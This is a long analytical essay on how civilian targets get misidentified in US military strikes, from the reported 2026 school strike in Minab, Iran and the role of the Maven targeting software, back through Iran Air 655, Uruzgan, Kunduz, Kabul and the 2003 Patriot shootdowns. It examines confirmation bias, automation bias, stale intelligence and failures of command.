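On 7 July CNN reported that the Pentagon's systems had warned of the problem before the attack. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) says the target-development software included alerts that information was years old and needed to be verified again. Senior commanders approved some of the targets anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (LiFO, 2026), a Greek account of the CNN story, says a senior officer had to approve adding a site to the strike list. Centcom declined to comment, and a White House official said only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States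 does not target civilians.

Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had started by updating records for mobile and higher-threat targets, leaving many fixed sites largely unverified. One reason to check mobile targets first is that a missile launcher can move within an hour. But a building's use can change even when its location doesn't, and the missiles that hit the school struck the location given in the records. Fixed sites are also the easiest to check in advance because analysts know exactly where to point the satellite.

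An alert that a record is old does not show that the record is wrong. If most entries on a list carry the same alert, staff may come to treat it as routine, and it does not help them find the one warehouse that has become a school. This may explain how CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts can both be true. The New Indian Express (2026) reports that investigators found confidence in the site's military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. Some people may have known that the data was old and still felt sure of what it described. One of CNN's sources was more critical, saying "it was obviously old info". The law professor Adil Haque called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*.

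The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed. If one entry in a hundred were out of date in a way that mattered, the list would contain about ten wrong targets.

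The United States had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades and chose the date of the attack, so commanders could have left a doubtful building off the first day's list and struck it a week later. Former officials regarded a thorough check as standard in these circumstances. One told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting, the optional review by the intelligence agencies, would be "unthinkable" for the opening day of a campaign. The Decoder reported that Centcom checked targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it used the optional review.

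No one from a civilian harm team reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut these teams, and Centcom had left them out of its planning. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. Staff would have mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed who was likely to be there and looked for less dangerous ways to strike. The officials who described the investigation were unsure whether this would have raised questions about the school.

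### Why several reviewers repeated one mistake

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and the launch crew all handle a target before a missile leaves the ship. This looks like a strong defence against error. If five people reviewed each target and each independently caught nine out of ten wrong entries, all five would miss only one wrong entry in 100,000.

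The calculation works only if the reviewers fail for unrelated reasons. When all five rely on the same database entry, the fifth has no more information than the first. If that entry lists a school as a naval facility, the missile can hit the school even when the lawyers, the staff who forecast civilian deaths and the launch crew all do their jobs properly.

The approvals can also make people more confident. A commander who sees that intelligence staff and lawyers have cleared a target may reasonably take this as several confirmations, when they have all passed on one old judgement. The repeated assurances at Baghuz also came from a single source, a Syrian partner. The source at Minab was a file, which is harder to question than a person on the radio.

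A useful check therefore has to bring in information from another source. For this site, a recent satellite image, the school's website or the 2019 remarks would each have been enough, and none required an agent in Minab. Wes Bryant, who until 2025 was the senior adviser on precision targeting at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". A serving official called it "colossal negligence".

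### The dispute over AI's part

Because Centcom was using the Maven Smart System, people asked within days whether AI had chosen the school. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets during the planning, issued precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The US version ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment to the Post.

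At that stage a former senior defence official cautioned the newspaper against concluding that Maven or generative AI was responsible. The United States had kept lists of Iranian targets for decades, and the official would have been surprised if the site was not already on one. Later reporting supports the official's view. The site had been wrongly classified as a naval facility years before the war, and officers entered it into Maven with that classification. Maven then included it among the recommended targets for the first day, so the software may have affected when the school was hit, but it did not produce the wrong classification.

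The investigation nevertheless faulted how people used the software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. The expectation is a form of automation bias, since people who believe the software has already checked for old data have less reason to check for it themselves.

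In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Maven also cut much of this work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. Cooper defended the approach in March, saying that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both statements can be true of the Minab strike, since a human decided to attack a place that the records described wrongly. According to NDTV, a former CIA director also told a conference that a human had made the decision with help from AI.

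Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies. Palantir's answer and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as promised while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. The Pentagon and Palantir can both help prevent that misunderstanding through training and design.

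In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI makes bad data more dangerous by letting a force act on it faster and more often. But she blames the Defense Department, because it designed the process it added the AI to and had abandoned practices meant to prevent this kind of mistake. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, long before Maven had its present role.

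Crootof wrote in April, before the reports about the 2019 remarks, the alerts and the reliance on Maven, but most of what has emerged since fits the argument. People failed to transfer the analyst's observation, commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts, and political leaders set the timetable. The outdated entry could have led to the same strike in a war without AI, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows. Part of the case against Maven depends on whether Centcom would have put the school on the first day's list if its staff had been able to prepare only a few hundred targets, and the published accounts do not settle this.

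### Checks added after the strike

Palantir has since built new functions into Maven. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies but gave no figures, so it is unclear how many wrong targets they find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms.

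In June the Pentagon introduced its own project using AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. Some targeting experts hope that such tools will compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. Checking public sources is more promising than rereading the same file. A program that examines only MIDB can detect that an entry is ten years old or contradicts itself, but it cannot find a school missing from the database. Public maps also contain errors, but probably not the same ones.

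If CNN's sources are right, the targeting software was already producing warnings before the strike, and commanders went ahead anyway. They could do the same with warnings from a new function unless the rules require someone to resolve each warning before the target can go on the list.

### The unpublished investigation and the UN finding

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Within a week, analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which establish what a strike hit. The DIA would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence in a third stage, but Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this review by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent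 strike and said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the DIA's director later lost the job.

A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that a thorough investigation by someone outside the agencies involved had replaced the third stage because the case clearly needed one. But one of Cohen's sources said the third stage and the investigation could have gone ahead at the same time. Cooper had ordered the investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, but Centcom kept it for further examination because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Meanwhile, Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although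 commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a recurrence. They wrote that, if Iranian officials' count of more than 175 dead is correct, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people. According to Stewart and Ali, the Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.

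The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. On 7 March Trump said the strike "was done by Iran", although Iran has no Tomahawks. In June he said "I don't think it was us". In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

In September, without waiting for the Pentagon's conclusion, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had breached its duty to take every feasible step to check what the building was. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence". It concluded that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. It reached the same conclusion about an attack that day in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people, according to the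 Hindustan Times. The finding does not bind any court, but prosecutors could use it later.

The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

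Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months before September. The Pentagon had not released it when the newspaper published its account on 21 September, and there is no sign that it has done so since. On 22 November, Sputnik reported that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike. The Sputnik article cited the UN mission's finding but no American finding.

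## How operators misread what their sensors show

At Minab, officers relied on an old record instead of looking at the building again. In other strikes, people watched the target for minutes or hours on working equipment and still misidentified it. Official investigators have examined four such cases: an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010, a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and an aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021. Each time, the people involved decided early what the target was and did not change their minds, although evidence against their view was available before they fired.

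Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Some reliance on earlier beliefs is sensible, since an unknown aircraft leaving a military airfield during a battle deserves more suspicion than the same aircraft on a quiet day. Operators go wrong when they count evidence that fits two explanations as proof of one, or explain away evidence that fits only the other. Stress and haste make both mistakes more likely because they leave less attention for checking. Poor communication then spreads the error, especially when people pass on a conclusion ("it's a fighter") without the readings behind it.

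### Iran Air 655: a climbing airliner reported as descending

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the findings of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

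US ships had standing guidance to treat any aircraft coming out of Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the airliner that label as it reached the sea. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and the Airbus sent only an ordinary code that both civilian and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor on the Vincennes saw a reply in a military mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The supervisor had left the console querying the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply may well have come from a military plane on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that tag on the ship's large display.

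Much of what followed seemed to fit an attack. The aircraft flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. It had left 27 minutes behind schedule and was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, though still well inside it, since the corridor was 20 miles wide. Intelligence had also warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. But a late airliner would look much the same if its pilots were busy with the climb and not listening to the distress frequency.

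One officer noticed the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. About two minutes later the tactical information coordinator, who passed air data to the team, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator used "every open spot" on the voice circuit and was eventually shouting. The ship's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so most of the team depended on someone reading it aloud from a small console.

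The ship's data tapes showed that the reports of a descent were wrong. The tapes had recorded the radar's measurements and the buttons that many of the operators pressed, and they showed a steady climb to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit the aircraft. The coordinator's console and that of the officer advising Rogers on air threats would both have shown the climb. That officer relayed the reports without checking the console, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

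Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit that belief. The crew's memories may have changed too. Several remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. According to the tapes, it was not at that height until about half a minute after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

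Some explanations for the reports of a descent rely less on psychology. Fogarty allowed that the coordinator might have read out the shrinking distance and that listeners might have taken it for altitude. *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis of the same data, explores a mix-up between track numbers, the labels that computers assign to aircraft. The airliner was first labeled 4474 and then 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship's report attached 4474 to a military aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong plane's data.

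Fogarty's timeline gives this idea some support. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds, and the plane then assigned that number was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes reported 445 knots for the airliner, which never exceeded about 385. This does not show that the coordinator made the same mistake, but if so, a better numbering system would have helped more than stress training.

### What the Aegis system got right

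The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner's position, height and transponder code, but people had entered the label it displayed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the Navy's report that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment".

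Neither the climb nor the ordinary code proved that the aircraft was civilian, but Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only information. The officers trusted one another's spoken reports over the system's accurate data, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same plane. Two of its crew recalled taking the plane for a Haj flight carrying pilgrims. The frigate's captain saw it at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat because it would not pass close to the Sides, was giving off no radar signals and, even if it was an F-14, had little ability to attack ships. But the Sides was not in a gunfight and the plane was not heading towards it, so comparing the two ships does not isolate the effect of stress.

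The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it decided the outcome, since a plane at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes and had already held fire once, at 20 miles. The reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Crowe thought Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and "the proof never came". If so, one correct altitude reading might not have saved the airliner, because the crew were looking for proof that it was harmless.

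Crowe had first told the public that the plane was outside its corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims. Several witnesses sincerely believed the plane had descended, and investigators needed the tapes to establish that it hadn't.

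### Uruzgan: a convoy taken for an attacking force

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada was following two SUVs and a pickup truck in Uruzgan, a few miles from where US Special Forces and Afghan troops were searching for insurgents around the village of Khod. The crew concluded that the vehicles were carrying insurgents on their way to attack the troops. Coalition aircraft struck the convoy and killed up to 23 people, all civilians. The passengers included students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, men looking for work in Iran, and families with children, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

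The ground commander had more time than Rogers. At 5:31 a.m., as a gunship above the convoy was running short of fuel, the commander judged that the vehicles were still too far away and decided to wait. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which reconstructs the morning from the investigation file, quotes the team's air controller saying, "We really need PID" (positive identification) "to start dropping". The controller was right that the team needed it, but spoke of identification as the last condition for a strike, when it could also have shown that these were not insurgents. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the vehicles did not stop until 6:15.

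The transcript of the drone crew's conversation shows that they discounted signs of children in the convoy. Children do not rule out insurgents in a vehicle, but they make it much less likely that the convoy is an assault force, and they should have raised the estimate of civilian deaths. The report by Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force "was ignored or downplayed" by the crew, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

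The commander on the ground, miles from the vehicles, depended on the crew's reports. If they left out the doubtful details, the commander received a firmer identification than the video justified. McHale also faulted the ground command posts. General Stanley McChrystal, who led NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers and ordered a review of training.

### Kunduz: a hospital matched by description

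Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship was supporting US Special Forces in Kunduz, a northern Afghan city that the Taliban had just overrun. Afghan partner troops planned to raid a compound belonging to Afghanistan's intelligence service. The gunship crew received the compound's coordinates but fired on a trauma hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, MSF). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) records at least 30 deaths. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

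The gunship had moved into a wider orbit to avoid a missile threat, which made its sensors less precise. From there, the coordinates appeared to fall in an empty field. The crew looked for something nearby that resembled a target, found a large compound about 300 metres away and asked the air controller on the ground whether this was the objective. The controller said yes 15 seconds later, but did not tell the crew that he could not see either compound and was relying on descriptions from Afghan partners. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller replied that the Taliban held it, "so those 9 PAX [people] are hostile".

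The gunship then moved overhead, where its sensors worked better, and a sensor operator entered the coordinates again. This time they led to the intelligence compound. The operator told the crew and asked to be completely sure before anyone was declared hostile. "Copy," the navigator answered, and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, although they had done so only from the old orbit. The ground team therefore never learned that the coordinates now pointed to a different building from the one the crew was watching.

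When the crew asked for a description, the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. A wall and several buildings would fit many sites in an Afghan city, but the gate was more specific. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. The crew debated whether the covering counted as an arch, then settled on the hospital. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that this was the objective.

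Confirmation bias does not fully explain the mistake, because the description did fit the hospital better than the intended target. Doctors Without Borders (2016) has asked what exactly the Afghan forces said about their target and how it came to match the hospital. But the crew relied on the description even though they already had more precise coordinates that contradicted it, and the controller had expressed "great confidence" in those coordinates.

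Checking the target building's coordinates against the no-strike list would also have revealed the mistake. The hospital had been on the list since October 2014, and MSF had sent its location to several headquarters again that week. But the planners left the list out of the operation's plan, and investigators found it was "available but not considered", according to The Washington Times (2016). The gunship's crew took off 69 minutes early without their usual briefing, and one of the aircraft's data links failed on the way. The crew sent the building's coordinates to headquarters only seconds before firing, and nobody read them back.

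The controller's vague request to "soften the target" made matters worse, and the crew discussed among themselves what it meant. Meanwhile the ground commander heard gunfire, believed that the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective, and authorised the strike to defend it. The convoy was not under fire and was still at the airfield, about nine kilometres from the objective. One of the gunship's sensors had been tracking it.

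The crew fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. By the twelfth minute, MSF had telephoned to say that its hospital was under attack. Headquarters asked the crew whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre to the south. The crew replied that all of it was landing in and around a T-shaped building, and for some minutes neither they nor headquarters realised that this building was the trauma centre. After the strike, an officer reviewed the gunship's recording with a legal adviser and believed the crew had correctly followed the procedure for confirming the target.

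Fogarty had to compare data tapes with people's memories, but in Kunduz the cockpit recording captured both the correct warning and the reply to it, so investigators could identify when the crew had the information to stop. According to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), the crew circled for more than an hour and repeatedly asked for confirmation. They took care to check the target, but directed most of their questions to people who could not see it.

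### Kabul: eight hours of ambiguous behaviour

On 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 Americans, a US strike cell in Qatar was looking for a Toyota Corolla that intelligence linked to another planned attack. The cell followed one for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. A drone strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

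According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, concluded that confirmation bias had led the team to see Ahmadi's activities as sinister. For example, the military reportedly mistook the water jugs Ahmadi had loaded into the car for explosives.

Eight hours of surveillance adds little evidence that a driver is a bomber if an innocent driver would behave in much the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts begin with a 10 per cent chance that the driver is a bomber, then see eight ordinary things, such as a stop at an office or containers going into the boot. If a bomber would do each with a probability of 90 per cent and an innocent driver with 80 per cent, each observation multiplies the odds by only 1.125. After all eight, assuming they are independent, the chance has risen to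 about 22 per cent. If the analysts instead treat each observation as twice as likely for a bomber, they reach about 97 per cent, and more surveillance misread in the same way would make them more certain.

Evidence of a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said reached this finding after weeks with the same data that the strike cell had to assess in hours, so the footage does not prove that anyone noticed the child at the time. The video also could not show who employed Ahmadi, which would have required another source.

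The surveillance video, the intelligence and the strike cell's communications revealed the gap between what the sensors showed and how the analysts read it. The full report is classified, so outsiders know that Said found confirmation bias but don't know which observations the analysts misread or whether anyone objected.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* compares the case with an Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023, which killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after their family loaded water jugs into a car. It suggests that algorithms trained on car bombs may have flagged both vehicles, but concedes it is impossible to know how the attackers selected them. People who expect a car bomb can make the same mistake without software.

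### Honest mistakes and faults of command

The official findings vary in severity. Nobody faced discipline over Iran Air 655, and Said found neither a violation of law nor criminal negligence in Kabul. Dawn reported that the military disciplined 16 people after Kunduz but court-martialed no one. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) quotes General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, as saying of the US personnel at Kunduz, "They were trying to do the right thing".

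There is good evidence, at least for the Vincennes and Kunduz, that people sincerely believed they had the right target. The recordings show them working openly on the assumption that it was hostile. But an honest mistake can still be negligent. In a 2015 news report archived at bmartin.cc, Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, said the errors at Kunduz amounted to "gross negligence". He objected that US forces had attacked a hospital without eyes on the target, access to a no-strike list or working communications.

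The Kunduz investigation supports much of this criticism. It blamed "leadership failures at many levels" over days as well as minutes, and found that the controller broke the command's guidance by declaring the nine people hostile. General John Campbell, who ordered the investigation, disapproved most of the general findings as "unrelated to the proximate cause of the strike". He kept findings about staffing, the aircraft's data systems and commanders' poor grasp of the rules of engagement, and approved the detailed answers about the strike. Considering only the proximate cause gives too much weight to whatever happened last, though a commander may reasonably separate the direct causes of a disaster from other problems. The missed briefing and the missing list removed chances to discover that the building was a hospital, even though they did not make the crew choose it.

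The chief conclusion of Fogarty's report was that no US naval personnel had been negligent, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. Yet the report and its endorsements also describe guidance to assume that every aircraft from Iran was hostile, screens that could not show altitude, and an inexperienced officer in a key air-defence post. Commanders and designers had made those choices long before the coordinator misreported the altitude.

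In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses Uruzgan to reject two broader assumptions, that reducing violations of the law is the key to protecting civilians and that civilian deaths from a lawful strike are regrettable but acceptable. Uruzgan fits this argument poorly, because McHale found inaccurate reporting, and better compliance with existing standards might have saved the convoy. Kabul fits better, because on Said's account no one broke the law and ten civilians died.

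In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said, the investigator, called the failures "an aggregate process breakdown", which moves some responsibility from individuals to the system. According to The Intercept (2021), the case showed that the evidence behind deadly strikes is often "razor thin". Confirmation bias can explain why analysts overrated such evidence, but someone also had to decide that it was enough for a strike.

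### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

After Iran Air 655, the Pentagon planned to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Campbell's recommendations after Kunduz included a review of every strike on a building and written instructions on using the no-strike list. After Kabul, Said recommended using a "red team" to question interpretations of intelligence.

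The earlier cases offer mixed, indirect evidence about assigning someone to object. On the Vincennes and over Kunduz, somebody raised the right objection without being assigned to. In response, the captain of the Vincennes raised a hand and the navigator over Kunduz said "Copy", but both teams carried on. A formal role might make objections easier to voice and harder to ignore. But, as with the software alerts before the Minab strike, an objection achieves little unless someone has to answer it. At Kunduz, reading the chosen building's coordinates to the ground team and comparing them with the original ones would have been a sufficient answer.

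A challenger who gets the same briefing and watches the same video may make the same mistake. In a case like Kabul, a second analyst could describe the driver's movements without being told that the car was suspect, and someone else could find out who owned the building where it stopped.

Eight hours is enough for that kind of work, but Rogers had less than four minutes. When time is that short, a fixed check is more practical than a debate. Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, particularly of a change in altitude just before firing. On the Vincennes, the officer could have done this by glancing at a console.

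Using challengers also carries risks. Constant objections may become routine, as constant alerts do, and a delay may let a real attacker through. To find out whether the role works, a force would have to compare teams with and without a challenger, counting both the mistakes they catch and the sound strikes they delay.

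## When operators follow wrong machine advice or reject right advice

On the Vincennes and over Kunduz, the equipment supplied accurate data that people misread or disregarded. When a computer labels or recommends a target, it may be wrong, and the person approving the strike has to notice the error. Operators can miss such errors by trusting the machine too much, or reject good advice by trusting it too little.

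*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike were at risk of errors of omission. These are harder to guard against, because a sceptical operator can at least question a wrong label.

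Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments often count any rejection of correct advice as aversion, but an operator who overrules the computer after examining the target carefully may be mistaken without being biased against computers. Real cases are also hard to classify. In their 2026 study of military cadets, Kahn and colleagues give Iran Air 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, although the ship's system had not identified the plane as an airliner.

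The same crew can be prone to both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so less of one bias does not mean more of the other. For example, a crew could accept every missile warning without question but ignore the computer when it labels an aircraft friendly.

### Why reliable machines make rare errors harder to catch

Operators learn from experience how often their checking finds an error. If a system raises 20 alerts a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, its operator will encounter an error about once every 50 days. On the other days, careful checking will only confirm the alerts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

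People who mostly watch a machine also lose practice at the job it does for them. The Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they notice faults later and take longer to step in. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Even an accurate system can produce a large share of false alarms if real threats are rare. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Army's Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the software detected every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its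 alarms would be false, even though it classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. An operator who knows only the 99.99 per cent figure will trust the alarms too much.

A more accurate system may still be safer even if its operators catch a smaller share of its errors. If a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its operators catch half of the errors, errors get through in 5 per cent of cases. If a better system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and its operators catch only a tenth of the errors, errors get through in 0.9 per cent. But the second system's operators remove very few errors, so a force that counts their check as a strong second safeguard will overestimate how safe the process is.

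### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but confidence grew after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that by 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

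On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the battery to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The Register (2004) reported that British officials linked the error to a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers coded radio queries. The officials also described the troops as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" and without equipment that could have helped them recognise the plane.

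Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, according to Ding (2024). Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Commanders had meanwhile added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

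This check failed on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

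US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the war. Two were friendly aircraft and nine were ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the missile interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so trusting the system also saved lives.

The Tornado shootdown is the clearer case of automation bias, because the computer gave a wrong label and the crew acted on it. In the second shootdown, the director also had a false track on the screen but had not yet decided to fire. The extra approval step failed because the person who took it did not know or remember what it would trigger.

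### Trained to trust the system

The evidence suggests that the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the computer. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and trainers did not teach crews about it. Hawley writes that the Army instead encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Army investigators criticised the training for its "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

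Ding puts more blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The friend-or-foe equipment had already performed badly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the system in a fixed sequence that left most user testing until the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Ding argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

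This is persuasive for the Tornado. If a crew has a minute or less and the approaching object does not answer the radio query, even a sceptical operator has little to check the label against, and the crew may be hit by a real missile if it holds fire. Expertise would probably have helped more in the second case, since a director who kept the firing mode in mind would have known what "ready" meant.

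After White's death the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley judges that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Commanders had good reason to distrust Patriot by then, so this was not simple algorithm aversion, but it would have done the same harm if another missile had come.

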